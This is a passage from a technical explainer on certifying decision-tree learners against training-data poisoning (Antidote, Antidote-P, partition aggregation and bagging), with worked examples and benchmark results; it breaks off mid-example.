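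Antidote analyzes the tree-learning algorithm as a program whose input is a training set. The analysis requires a compact description of many training sets and a version of each step of the algorithm, called an abstract transformer, that works on such descriptions. Each transformer must be sound, meaning that its output covers whatever the original step would produce from any of the training sets described.

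### Following only the trace of one input

Describing all the trees that could result from thousands of training sets would be difficult. Antidote avoids this because it has to settle the label of only one input, which passes through a single trace. Drews and colleagues therefore start from a learner that builds only this trace. It repeats three steps, up to the maximum depth:

1. If all the labels in the current training set agree, stop.
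2. Find the best split. If no split has elements on both sides, stop.
3. Keep the elements on the same side of the split as x, and discard the rest.

At the end, the learner predicts the majority label of the remaining elements. Given the 13 elements and an input of 18, it chooses the split x ≤ 10, keeps the four black elements above 10 and predicts black. It doesn't grow the left branch. Its prediction still matches the full tree's, because each branch depends only on the elements in it.

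### One pair for all the training sets

Antidote uses a pair (T, n) to represent the training set T and every subset of T that lacks up to n elements. This is exactly the perturbed set for deletions, so the analysis starts without loss of precision. For the 13 elements and n = 2, the pair represents 92 training sets.

The transformers change T and n directly and never list the subsets. If T_φ is the part of T on x's side of a split φ, then keeping that side turns (T, n) into

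(T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)).

The minimum is needed because a side with one element cannot lose two. For an input of 5 and the split x ≤ 10, the result is the nine elements with x ≤ 10, of which up to two may be missing. This pair represents 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 training sets, each of which can occur.

The check for a pure node is more complicated because some of the training sets may be pure while others are not. For each class, Antidote computes how many elements of other classes would have to be removed. Among the nine elements, removing the black ones at 0 and 4 leaves seven white ones and uses both allowed removals, so Antidote records the seven white elements with n = 0 as one way for the learner to stop. A pure black set would need seven removals, which is too many. The training sets that are not pure go on to the next split. For simplicity, Antidote passes on the whole pair, including the pure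 set it has already recorded, which is sound but slightly imprecise.

### Ranges for the class shares

At the end of the trace, Antidote needs to know which label can win the vote. If c of the elements in T belong to a class, removing up to n elements leaves between c − n and c of them, in a set with between |T| − n and |T| elements. Simple interval division then puts the share of the class in the range

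[(c − n) / |T|, c / (|T| − n)],

with the lower end never below 0 and the upper end never above 1.

The left leaf has seven white elements and two black ones. With n = 2, this formula gives a white share of [5/9, 1] and a black share of [0, 2/7]. The value 5/9 counts two removals in the numerator but none in the denominator, which is impossible for any training set. If two white elements are missing, seven elements remain and the white share is 5/7, so the exact range is [5/7, 1]. The formula treats the numerator and denominator as independent, the same error that interval arithmetic makes when it subtracts an unknown number from itself.

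The lowest possible white share, 0.56, is above the highest possible black share, 0.29, so white wins the vote in all 46 training sets. Drews and colleagues prove in their soundness theorem that x is robust for the budget n if, at the end of the analysis, the range of one class lies entirely above the ranges of all the others. The proof relies on each step of the analysis being sound, meaning that no step drops a possible training set from the description.

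The simple formula's imprecision matters with larger budgets. If the split at 10 stayed in place, white would win the vote in this leaf after any four removals. The exact ranges prove this, but the simple formula proves it only for up to three removals. For four, its lower bound on the white share is 3/9, which is less than its upper bound on the black share, 2/5.

### Which splits might win

Antidote must also determine which split the learner would choose, and this may differ between the training sets. It calculates a range for each split's score. For each side of the split, it derives an impurity range from the ranges of the class shares and multiplies this by the range of possible sizes. It then adds the results for the two sides.

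A split cannot be chosen if the lowest score in its range is above the highest score in some other split's range. Antidote discards such splits and keeps the rest as candidates. This also handles ties, since two splits with the same score both remain candidates.

The next table shows the ranges for two splits of the 13 elements when one element may be missing. An input of 5 reaches a white majority if the split is x ≤ 10 and a black majority of five to four if it is x ≤ 3.

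| Split | Score on all 13 elements | True range for n = 1 | Range with simple division | Range with exact shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | 1.75 to 3.11 | 1.33 to 5.63 | 1.50 to 3.94 |
| x ≤ 3 | 5.94 | 4.44 to 5.94 | 2.67 to 9.46 | 3.00 to 8.29 |

The true ranges do not overlap, so x ≤ 3 is never the best split after one removal. But the ranges Antidote calculates overlap even with exact class shares, so it has to keep x ≤ 3 as a possible best split. With simple division, it keeps all twelve splits. Antidote therefore cannot certify the input 5 for n = 1, although every tree learned after removing up to three elements classifies it as white. Drews and colleagues use this dataset to explain their method and correctly note that x ≤ 10 remains a best split whichever two elements are missing, but their published interval rules are too coarse to prove it.

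The ranges are so wide partly because impurity multiplies a share p by 1 − p, and interval arithmetic lets the two vary independently. For the left leaf with n = 2, it allows an impurity of 0.73, although the maximum with two classes is 0.5. Antidote also gives each side of a split the full budget, so a score for n = 2 allows for up to four missing elements. Finally, it compares the best case for one split with the worst case for another, and these may require different elements to be missing.

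These errors shrink when n is small compared with the training set, but one element is 8% of a training set of 13. Suppose every element occurred 100 times, with each copy counted separately. For n = 10, x ≤ 10 would be the only possible winner, and the input 5 would be certified. With simple division, Antidote would certify this input up to n = 46. Changing its prediction would require deleting 340 white elements between 7 and 10, so Antidote would prove robustness to only about a seventh of the deletions the prediction can withstand.

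### Merging cases, or keeping them apart

If several splits might win, the learner could continue with several different sets of elements. Antidote can merge the resulting pairs into one, an operation called a join:

(T₁, n₁) ⊔ (T₂, n₂) = (T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)).

The merged pair must cover everything the two original pairs covered. To get from the union to a training set of the second pair, one must remove every element found only in T₁ and then up to n₂ more. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the new budget is the larger of the two totals.

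The budget grows quickly when the two sets have little in common. Drews and colleagues give an example with nine elements, one of which may be missing. The input is 4, and they suppose that the winning split could be x ≤ 3 or x ≤ 4. Under x ≤ 4 the input goes left, with the elements at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under x ≤ 3 it goes right, with the elements at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The two sets share only the element at 4, so each has four elements that the other lacks. Their join is the original nine elements with a budget of 4 + 1 = 5.

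The only effect of the two splits is thus to raise n from 1 to 5. Before the join, the two pairs represented six training sets each, or 12 in total, whereas the merged pair represents 382.

To avoid this loss, Drews and colleagues developed a second version of Antidote, which they call disjunctive. It keeps a list of separate pairs and applies every later step to each of them. A join just combines two lists. To certify x, the analysis has to reach the same label for every pair on the list.

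Suppose the possible winners for the nine elements are x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 3, one element may be missing, and the input is 3. Under x ≤ 0 the input ends up with seven white elements and one black one, and under x ≤ 3 with three white and one black. White remains the majority in both cases whichever element is missing, so the disjunctive version proves that the label is white. The join contains all nine elements and has a budget of 6. Removing six white elements leaves one white and two black, so the merged version finds no proof.

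However, the list can grow exponentially with depth. If ten splits remain possible at each of four levels, it may contain up to 10,000 pairs. Drews and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between precision and time and memory use.

### Thresholds that depend on the missing elements

As shown earlier, deletions can create new thresholds for numerical features. Listing every threshold that could arise from up to n deletions would make the analysis much slower.

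Drews and colleagues treat the threshold as a range. If a and b are neighbouring feature values in T, the single abstract split x ≤ [a, b) stands for all thresholds from a up to, but not including, b. Every training element falls on the same side of all these thresholds, since none has a value between a and b. The number of abstract splits therefore does not grow with n, and the 13 elements still have twelve.

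If the input lies inside the range, however, it could fall on either side of the threshold, so Antidote follows both branches. An input of 10.2, for example, lies in the gap between 10 and 11, so Antidote does not certify it. This is correct, because deleting the element at 10 would change the input's label. But the method can be too conservative. If 100 elements shared each value, one deletion could not move the threshold from 10.5, yet the abstract split would still allow any threshold in the gap.

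### How much Antidote could certify

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets with maximum tree depths from 1 to 4. Iris contains measurements of flowers from three species, and Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer contain data on tumours that may be malignant. The other two are versions of MNIST-1-7, which contains 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. One version keeps the pixels' grey levels, which Antidote treats as real numbers. The other makes every pixel black or white, so a split only has to separate the two values and the difficulty with thresholds doesn't arise.

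Drews and colleagues doubled the budget until no input passed, then searched between that budget and the last one at which some input passed. Each attempt had a one-hour time limit. In the main results, an input counts as certified if either version of Antidote found a proof.

On the grey-level images with depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images for n = 64, which is about 0.5% of the training set. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered roughly 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. For one image of a seven, Antidote found a proof for n = 192 in 90 seconds. A depth of 2 is reasonable for this task, since Meyer and colleagues later measured an accuracy of 97% for a depth-2 tree on the same data, and a third level would have added no more than one percentage point.

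Drews and colleagues see these results as correcting the common view that small changes in the data make decision trees behave very differently. For the 38 images, up to 64 inserted elements could not have changed the prediction. But the images are an easy case, because a one and a seven differ clearly and the training set is large, so a good split scores much better than the alternatives. On Iris, 1% of the training set is a single element, so a result for the same percentage budget is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do.

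The method's running time also limits its practical use. At 800 seconds per image, checking all 2,163 test images would take about 20 days on one processor core, although the checks are independent and could run in parallel on many processors. That speed is acceptable for a bank that wants a certificate for a disputed loan decision, but too slow for checking every message in a spam filter.

### What it means when the proof fails

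Antidote fails when the final ranges overlap or when it runs out of memory or time. It does not produce a training set that would change the prediction in any of these cases, so a failed proof is not evidence of an attack. The 62 images without a certificate at n = 64 may include many robust ones, just as the input 5 is robust but gets no certificate.

To show that an input is not robust, a defender has to find a set of elements whose removal changes its label. Meyer and colleagues tried this with random changes to the training data. They refuted robustness for some inputs, but many others remained neither certified nor refuted, and they call for more systematic ways of finding harmful changes. Until such methods exist, the share of certified inputs is only a lower bound on the share of robust ones, and the gap between the two is unknown for any dataset too large to check exhaustively.

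When defenders compare two trees, the one with fewer certificates may be more vulnerable, or its splits may be harder to analyse. Running the same attack on both would help, because a successful attack proves that a prediction is vulnerable and a missing certificate does not.

### Why deeper trees are out of reach

Drews and colleagues identify tree depth and the number of poisoned elements as the main limits on the method. Increasing either widens the ranges, so fewer proofs succeed. Greater depth also increases the number of separate cases.

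The proofs weaken quickly as the tree gets deeper. When the learner keeps one side of a split, the number of elements falls, but the budget usually does not, because all the missing elements might have been on that side. If each split divides the 13,007 images evenly, about 3,250 remain after two levels, and a budget of 64 is 2% of them. After four levels, about 813 remain, and the budget is 8% of them. After eight levels, only about 51 remain, fewer than the budget, so Antidote can prove only that the share of each class lies between 0 and 1.

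This weakness arises partly because small nodes are easier to change, and no improvement in the analysis could certify predictions that an attacker can actually alter. But the method also contributes to it. An attacker who uses some elements to change an upper split may have fewer left to change the leaf, whereas Antidote allows for all n at every level.

Forests and boosting raise further problems. The analysis assumes a deterministic learner, while a random forest draws random samples and features for each tree. Someone who recorded these draws could apply Antidote to each tree separately. If more than half of the trees were certified for the same label, the majority vote would also be certified. But the budget for each tree would have to cover every copy of a missing element in its sample. Practitioners also tend to grow the trees in a forest much deeper than four levels.

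Boosted trees are even harder to analyse this way, because a missing element can change the targets that later trees learn from. The pair (T, n) only describes training sets whose remaining elements are unchanged. An analysis of boosting would also need a range for every target, and these ranges would widen with each tree.

### Later improvements

Meyer and colleagues built their program, Antidote-P, on Antidote. Antidote-P also handles flipped labels and missing data, and it improves one step of the original analysis by computing exact ranges for the class shares. For the left leaf with up to two deletions, its formula gives a white share of [5/7, 1]. It still computes impurities and scores with ordinary interval arithmetic, and Meyer and colleagues leave a more precise description than intervals to future work.

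Like the disjunctive version of Antidote, Antidote-P keeps separate cases and can run out of memory. Some tests with larger budgets failed because they needed more than 96 gigabytes. The main experiments use trees of depth 1 or 2, with a few additional runs at depth 3. The extension therefore did much more to widen the range of attacks that such proofs cover than to increase the size of the trees.

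With two classes, the bounds on a split's score could be tightened with little computation. Deleting an element never raises the score, so the highest possible score is the one on the full training set. Finding the lowest takes only a few calculations, one for each way of dividing the removals between the colours and the two sides. On the 13 elements, these bounds would rule out x ≤ 3 for n = 1 and n = 2, so the input 5 would be certified. Certification would still fail for n = 3, because the lowest possible score for x ≤ 3 (2.86) is below the highest possible score for x ≤ 10 (3.11), although no single training set produces both.

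*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method for other models that is both sound and complete, and calls it the first such method for training-time attacks. It combines the attack, the training process and the evaluation of the model in a single optimisation problem with some integer variables and some quadratic constraints. If a solver finishes this problem, it finds either the most harmful attack within the budget or a proof that no attack succeeds, so no input remains undecided.

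The paper extends earlier methods that calculate ranges for a model's parameters after each training iteration. This approach suits models such as neural networks, which learn by adjusting parameters many times. A greedy tree learner makes a short series of discrete choices, so the result does not apply to it directly. Integer variables could in principle represent the choice of a split, but a solver would have to compare every candidate split at every level, which might take far too long.

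Training a decision tree on every possible subset is an exact method, but it is practical only for very small budgets. There seems to be no exact method yet for budgets as large as the 64 elements in the MNIST test, and no version of Antidote for deep trees or forests.

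## Certificates for flipped labels, missing data and combinations

Antidote can rule out only attacks that inserted elements. Antidote-P, the extension by Meyer and colleagues, also covers changed labels and withheld records. It analyses the learner in much the same way, differing mainly in how it calculates the ranges for the class shares.

### New ranges for the class shares

Suppose a node holds |T| elements, of which c belong to a certain class, and up to m elements are missing. The share of the class is lowest if all m missing elements belong to other classes, and highest if they all belong to this one:

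[c / (|T| + m), (c + m) / (|T| + m)].

In the example with 13 elements, the left leaf has seven white elements and two black ones. With up to two missing elements, the white share is between 7/11 and 9/11 and the black share is between 2/11 and 4/11, so the leaf still predicts white.

This one range covers infinitely many training sets. A missing element could have any value, such as 2.5 or 2.51, but once it is in the leaf, only its label affects the vote.

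With up to l label flips, the number of elements stays the same:

[(c − l) / |T|, (c + l) / |T|],

where the ends cannot go below 0 or above 1. Two flips give a white share of 5/9 to 1 and a black share of 0 to 4/9. White still wins, but in the worst case by one element instead of three.

For a combination of up to m insertions, l flips and k deletions, the range is

[(c − l − k) / (|T| − k + m), (c + l + m) / (|T| − k + m)],

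again limited to values between 0 and 1. If the node has too few elements of the relevant class to flip or delete, the formula uses the number available. One change of each kind gives the left leaf the same ranges as two flips.

Meyer and colleagues prove that the ranges for a single kind of change are exact, meaning that some permitted training set reaches each end. The combined range is sound but can be too wide. (Two of their printed examples contradict the formulas. For nine elements with four positive labels, the positive share is 4/10 to 5/10 with one missing element and 3/9 to 5/9 with one flip, not 4/10 to 6/10 and 4/9 to 6/9.)

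### A hiring example

Meyer and colleagues illustrate the method with the test scores of nine job applicants. A company rejected the applicants with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 and hired those with 5, 6, 7 and 9. A depth-1 tree splits at score ≤ 3.

Suppose the company wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant. The rejected Black applicants have scores of 1 and 8, so there are three possible training sets: the original and one for each corrected label. A new applicant with a score of 7 reaches the right leaf, where four of the five labels are positive. If the rejection at 8 was wrong, all five should be positive. The positive share is therefore between 0.8 and 1 and the negative share between 0 and 0.2, which certifies the prediction "hire".

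This argument requires the split to stay the same. Comparing the possible splits on the test score confirms that score ≤ 3 is best for all three training sets. Meyer and colleagues write that their method also leaves only this split, but their published interval rules are too coarse to exclude score ≤ 7. Under those rules, score ≤ 3 has a range of 0 to 4 and score ≤ 7 has a range of 2.57 to 6.57. Because the ranges overlap, the second split remains possible, and it would send the new applicant to a leaf that could predict either label. The same problem occurred with Antidote for the input 5 in the 13-element example.

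### Splits that only a missing element would create

A missing element can fall on either side of a split, so Antidote-P allows for up to m additional elements on each side when it calculates the score range. This is conservative because the same element cannot be on both sides.

A missing element can also create a new threshold. Meyer and colleagues define their method for a fixed list of candidate splits and do not discuss this possibility. In the 13-element example, a fixed list might contain only the midpoints between the existing values. The learner would then classify an input of 10.2 as white whichever single element was added. But an ordinary learner recalculates the midpoints, so adding a missing black element at 10.1 would move its threshold to 10.05 and change the prediction to black. A certificate based on the fixed list would not cover this change.

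Antidote's threshold ranges can fix this, because they leave an input of 10.2 uncertified. For inputs outside the gap between 10 and 11, the score ranges already cover the new threshold, because they allow the missing element to be on either side. The list would also need a split beyond each end of the data, since a missing element at 20 could make the learner split at 17. Neither change is needed for features with a fixed set of values, such as black-and-white pixels.

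### Limiting the changes to one group

An analyst who suspects errors only in certain records can limit the allowed changes to those records. For label flips, Antidote-P then counts only the suspect records in each node. In the hiring example, the positive share could fall to 0.6 if any label could be wrong, but it cannot fall below 0.8 if only the labels of rejected Black applicants could be wrong.

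Knowing that all missing records come from a group defined by its features, such as women, does not narrow the range of possible label shares in a node that the group can reach, because the missing records could still have any label. Knowing their label does narrow the range. In the 13-element example, if at most two elements are missing and all of them are white, the white share in the left leaf is at least 7/9 instead of 7/11.

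These restrictions can greatly increase the number of certificates. On COMPAS, with flips limited to 1% of the training set, the share of certified test inputs rose from 3.0% to 24.2% when only the positive labels of Black defendants could be wrong. But these certificates do not apply if the errors are in other records.

### How many predictions Antidote-P certified

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on four datasets: Drug Consumption (1,262 training elements), COMPAS (4,629), Adult Income (32,561) and the black-and-white version of MNIST-1-7 (13,007). For each dataset, they chose the smallest tree depth at which another level would add no more than one percentage point of accuracy. This gave a depth of 1 for Drug Consumption (76% accuracy) and COMPAS (64%), and a depth of 2 for Adult Income (83%) and MNIST-1-7 (97%).

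The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified. Budgets are percentages of the training set, and combined budgets are split equally between the two kinds of change. A dash marks tests that ran out of memory.

| Change | Dataset | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Missing | COMPAS | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
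| Missing | Adult Income | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Missing | MNIST-1-7 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 88 | 85 | 68 |
| Flipped | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| Flipped | COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Flipped | Adult Income | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
| Flipped | MNIST-1-7 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 63 | 38 |
| Missing and flipped | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 38.0 |
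| Missing and flipped | COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 41.6 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Missing and flipped | Adult Income | 95.9 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 49.0 | – | – |
| Missing and flipped | MNIST-1-7 | 100 | 95 | 91 | 87 | 67 | 62 |

The rates for missing and fake elements combined were within nine percentage points of those for missing elements alone at the same total budget.

A budget of 0.1% is about one element on Drug Consumption and 32 on Adult Income, so the datasets are less comparable than the percentages suggest. The high rates on Drug Consumption therefore mostly concern very small attacks. Meyer and colleagues attribute the low rates on COMPAS to its poor separation. Even the best first split leaves an average impurity of 0.45 on COMPAS, compared with 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.30 on Adult Income.

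On most datasets, a proof typically took less than a tenth of a second. On Adult Income with flipped labels, a proof took 0.6 seconds at a budget of 0.1%, 810 seconds at 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory at 0.6%. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct feature values, compared with 53 for COMPAS, and each value adds a split to check.

Deeper trees received far fewer certificates. On Drug Consumption, with flips limited to 0.1% of labels, the share of predictions certified fell from 94.5% at depth 1 to 83.8% at depth 2 and 8.5% at depth 3. This budget allows only about one flip, so retraining the tree with each of the 1,262 labels flipped in turn would show how many of the uncertified predictions can change. Meyer and colleagues do not report such a check.

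### Differences between demographic groups

When label flips were limited to 0.4%, Antidote-P certified the COMPAS predictions for about half of the White women, 38.8% of the White men and none of the Black defendants. The gaps on Adult Income were much smaller. Black men had a certification rate about five points below the other groups, and White women also did at larger budgets. Meyer and colleagues did not compare racial groups on Drug Consumption because more than 91% of the people in it are White.

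A rate of exactly zero is surprising for a depth-1 tree. If no possible split had tested race, some Black defendants would presumably have received the same certificate as White defendants with similar records. The program therefore probably could not rule out a split on race at this budget. Because it uses score ranges, the program can keep splits that would never be chosen, so the method itself may have caused part of the gap.

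The random tests mentioned earlier suggest that the data caused some of it too. Meyer and colleagues took 100 COMPAS test inputs and retrained the tree on 10,000 randomly altered training sets. With 3% of the labels flipped, they found a changed prediction for 50% of the Black women, 37% of the Black men, 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. These are real reversals, but 100 people are too few to compare four groups precisely.

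The gap also depends on which labels the analyst suspects. When only positive labels of Black defendants could be wrong, which represents over-policing, about half of each group received certificates at 0.4%, but from 1.1% upwards the rates were 32.9% for White defendants and zero for Black defendants. When only negative labels of White defendants could be wrong, which represents under-policing, the gaps almost disappeared and Black men had the highest rate. Both assumptions describe the same inequality, so an auditor who reports only one of them could mislead readers.

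None of these rates measures whether the predictions are correct or fair.

### Malicious changes and honest errors

A certificate holds regardless of why the data changed. For example, a proof that covers up to 20 missing records applies whether an attacker deleted them or a survey skipped a poor neighbourhood.

The worst case can, however, be far too pessimistic for random errors. In the 13-element example, only one of the 715 ways to delete four elements reverses the depth-1 prediction for an input of 5, which is to delete those at 7, 8, 9 and 10. Losing four records at random would therefore change the prediction with a probability of about 0.14%.

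COMPAS shows a similar contrast. With flips limited to 0.5%, Antidote-P certified 9.3% of the test inputs, while the 10,000 random trials reversed the predictions for only 4 of 100. Nearly all the uncertified predictions survived every random trial but could still be vulnerable to an attacker who chose the labels carefully. Random flips also barely affected the random forests that Khan and Abusaqer tested, but those forests could still be vulnerable to carefully chosen flips.

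Simulating random errors is therefore a better way to estimate the risk from typing mistakes, and a certificate is better protection against an attacker. Discrimination falls between these cases. A manager who consistently underrates women makes errors that are concentrated in one group and may all go in the same direction, but doesn't choose them to change a particular prediction. Simulating independent random flips would underestimate the effect of these errors. A certificate restricted to that group fits this case better, although it still assumes the worst pattern of errors within the group.

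### Dataset multiplicity and later work

In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) apply the same idea to other models. They consider all the datasets that more accurate or less biased data collection could plausibly have produced, and ask how much a prediction varies between them. In their example, a company's model proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If the women in the training data may each have been underpaid by up to $10,000, the possible proposals range from $68,000 to $83,000.

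Meyer and colleagues can calculate such ranges exactly for linear models with wrong labels. A linear regression prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Each label change therefore has the same effect whatever happens to the other labels, and the worst case is the k changes with the largest effects in one direction. In a decision tree, the effect of one change depends on the others, as the four deletions show. Meyer and colleagues call an exact analysis of decision trees currently impractical.

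With up to 1% of the training labels wrong, 84.4% of predictions were robust on MNIST-1-7, 61.3% on mortgage applications and 50.7% on a census income task. Because the method is exact, the remaining predictions can change under some set of label errors within that budget. Low robustness at a 1% budget can therefore reflect real vulnerability rather than an imprecise proof.

Meyer and colleagues also tested a faster method that calculates a range for each of the model's parameters. With 2% label errors, the exact method certified about 80% of the income and digit predictions as robust, while the faster one certified none. Antidote-P also relies on ranges and may miss many robust predictions too.

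A prediction without a certificate can still be useful if someone reviews it. Meyer and colleagues suggest referring such cases to a person or choosing the most favourable plausible outcome, though a bank with limited money to lend can rarely do the second. Gupta and colleagues propose that people who want to contest a decision look for the smallest set of training labels that could have changed it if flipped. If any of those labels are wrong, the person has grounds for an objection.

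When Meyer and colleagues published Antidote-P in 2021, Antidote was the only other method they knew of that could certify decision-tree learning against changes to the training data. Some newer methods give exact results but apply to other models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers label flips for neural networks and for ensembles whose members learn from separate parts of the data.

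## Voting over trees trained on separate parts of the data

Antidote and Antidote-P analyse an ordinary tree learner, and their proofs fail or take too long when the trees are deep, the budget is large or the model combines many trees. A defender who can choose the learner can avoid this analysis by having many trees vote and ensuring that each inserted or deleted element can influence only one of them. The defender can then calculate from the vote counts how many changes the majority can withstand.

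### From votes to a certificate

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turn this idea into a learning procedure with four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each element, a whole number that depends only on the element's own contents.
2. Divide the hash by k, the number of parts, and put elements with the same remainder into the same part.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. Let the k models vote on the input. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

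When a hash assigns each element to a part, inserting or deleting an element changes only one part. The models trained on the other parts stay the same, provided that training is deterministic. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the elements in each part and fixing the random seed. Assigning elements to parts in rotation would not work, because inserting one near the start would move all the later ones to different parts.

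Suppose the winning class leads another class by g votes. In the worst case, a changed part makes one model switch from the winner to that other class, which reduces the lead by two. After r changes, the lead is therefore at least g − 2r. The winner keeps its place as long as this number is at least 0 if it wins ties against the other class, or at least 1 if it loses them. The certified budget is thus

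⌊g/2⌋ if the winner wins ties, and ⌊(g − 1)/2⌋ if it loses them,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With more than two classes, the certificate is the smallest of these numbers over all the other classes.

For example, suppose 50 trees vote 38 to 12 for white, a lead of 26. Switching 13 votes would produce a 25 to 25 tie. The certificate therefore covers 13 changes if white wins ties, but only 12 if black does, because the tie would then reverse the prediction.

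The 13-element dataset can be split into three parts by using the remainder of x after division by 3 as the hash. The parts contain the elements at 0, 3, 9 and 12, at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and at 2, 8, 11 and 14. A depth-1 tree trained on any of these parts predicts white for an input of 5. (In the first part two splits tie, but both lead to white.) The vote is unanimous, so no single insertion or deletion can change the result. Antidote could not certify this input for even one deletion, although the ordinary tree withstands three. However, the new certificate applies only to the vote of the three trees, not to a single tree trained on all 13 elements.

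The argument compares the training set with every set that differs from it by any combination of at most r insertions and deletions. It therefore applies whether the defender starts from a clean set or from one that may already be poisoned. It also holds even though an attacker can choose from infinitely many elements to insert.

### Replacements, label flips and copies

A replacement can affect two parts, because the old element and the new one may have different hashes. A label flip affects only one part if the hash ignores labels. The certified budgets for the vote of 38 to 12 are as follows.

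| Kind of change | Parts affected by one change | Budget if white wins ties | Budget if black wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion or deletion | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Label flip, hash ignores labels | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Label flip, hash uses labels | up to 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Replacement | up to 2 | 6 | 6 |

Identical copies of an element have the same hash, so they all go to the same part. A spammer who marks fifty copies of one message as legitimate can therefore change at most one vote. To affect fifty votes, the spammer needs messages whose hashes put them in different parts, and small differences in the text may be enough. The hash function doesn't need to be secret because the certificate already assumes that every change affects a different part.

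The certificate also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the attacker's pattern must not already fool models trained on unpoisoned data. If it does, the attack is evasion, and no guarantee about the training set can rule it out.

If an attacker can change only labels, the features of the whole training set remain trustworthy, so every model can use all of them. Levine and Feizi use this fact in a second version of their method. For the handwritten ones and sevens, they first divide the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels. Each label then counts as one vote on which cluster contains the ones. The resulting classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction withstands 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training set. On a black-and-white version of these images, Antidote-P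 certified 38% of the test inputs against flips of up to 1% of the training labels.

This case is unusually favourable because the images fall into the right two groups almost by themselves. The classifier is also not a tree, and an ordinary tree learner cannot use unlabelled elements.

### Why an ordinary random forest gives no such guarantee

A random forest also decides by voting, but its trees learn from overlapping samples, and an element usually appears in about 63% of them. Changing one element can therefore affect more than half of the trees, so a vote count that assumes every affected tree could change its vote cannot certify a prediction against even one change.

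Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, state that, in general, bagging can withstand fewer changes than the smallest number of elements that together appear in more than half of the samples. This limit applies to any proof that uses only the samples and the votes. A real forest may be much more robust, because changing one element rarely gives an attacker full control of a tree. Showing this requires analyzing the trees themselves.

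Smaller samples give limited protection because some elements still land in many samples by chance. Chen and colleagues trained 20 models on a bank marketing dataset of 35,211 elements, giving each model a 5% sample. An element appears in one sample on average, but roughly ten elements should appear in six or more. Changing two of those can be enough to affect a majority of the models. Accordingly, ordinary bagging guaranteed 4,449 of 10,000 test predictions against one change and none against two.

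When a hash assigned the elements instead, the corresponding numbers were 9,718 and 9,209, and with a budget of five the number was still 4,930. Accuracy without an attack was about the same for both sampling methods. The models in this test were naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate a probability for each class from the individual features, but the same counting argument applies to trees.

Chen and colleagues' version, hash bagging, allows samples to overlap by using several hash functions, each of which splits the data into its own set of separate parts. One insertion or deletion then affects at most one sample per hash function. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also uses every element in several models, in a fixed pattern that limits how many models a change can affect.

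### Certificates from random samples and random noise

Random samples can still support a certificate if they are small and the defender considers every sample that could have been drawn. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves such a guarantee for bagging with any learning algorithm. The guarantee covers insertions, deletions and modifications, and the number of changes it permits cannot be raised without assumptions about the algorithm.

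The basic reasoning uses probabilities instead of vote counts. Levine and Feizi apply it to label flips, with each model trained on 50 labels chosen at random from 60,000. If an attacker flips 200 labels, a random sample has a 15.4% chance of containing at least one of them. At worst, that share of the models switches from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 30.8 percentage points. With 1,200 separate parts of 50 labels each, 200 flips affect at most 16.7% of the models and the required lead is 33.3 points, so random sampling is slightly better in theory.

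Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the defender trains perhaps several hundred models and estimates the lead from their votes. The certificate must allow for the estimation error and holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues report that 91.1% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified for 100 changes. Levine and Feizi say that their certificates cover more changes for the median image, and these certificates hold with certainty.

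Randomised smoothing adds noise to the training data instead of leaving elements out. As Levine and Feizi describe it, a 2020 method by Rosenfeld and colleagues flips each training label with a fixed probability and predicts the consensus over all the noisy training sets. An attacker's flips then change the distribution of noisy sets only slightly. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the consensus without repeated training, so the certificate is exact. On the ones and sevens, the method certified predictions against up to 2,000 flips, but its best certified accuracy was below 70%.

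Trees seem to have no comparable formula, because a noisy label can change a split and everything below it. A defender would have to train many trees on noisy data and accept a certificate that has some probability of being wrong.

Adding noise to the features gives much weaker guarantees. Levine and Feizi cite a method by Weber and colleagues whose largest certificate on the ones and sevens allowed a total change of two pixels across all 13,007 images.

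### Certifying many predictions together

A certificate for one input covers the case where the attacker uses every allowed training-set change against that input. An availability attack must change many predictions with a single poisoned training set, and the changes that reverse one prediction may not reverse another. Adding up individual certificates therefore overstates the possible damage.

Consider three trees, a budget of one change, and three inputs that all receive a majority for white:

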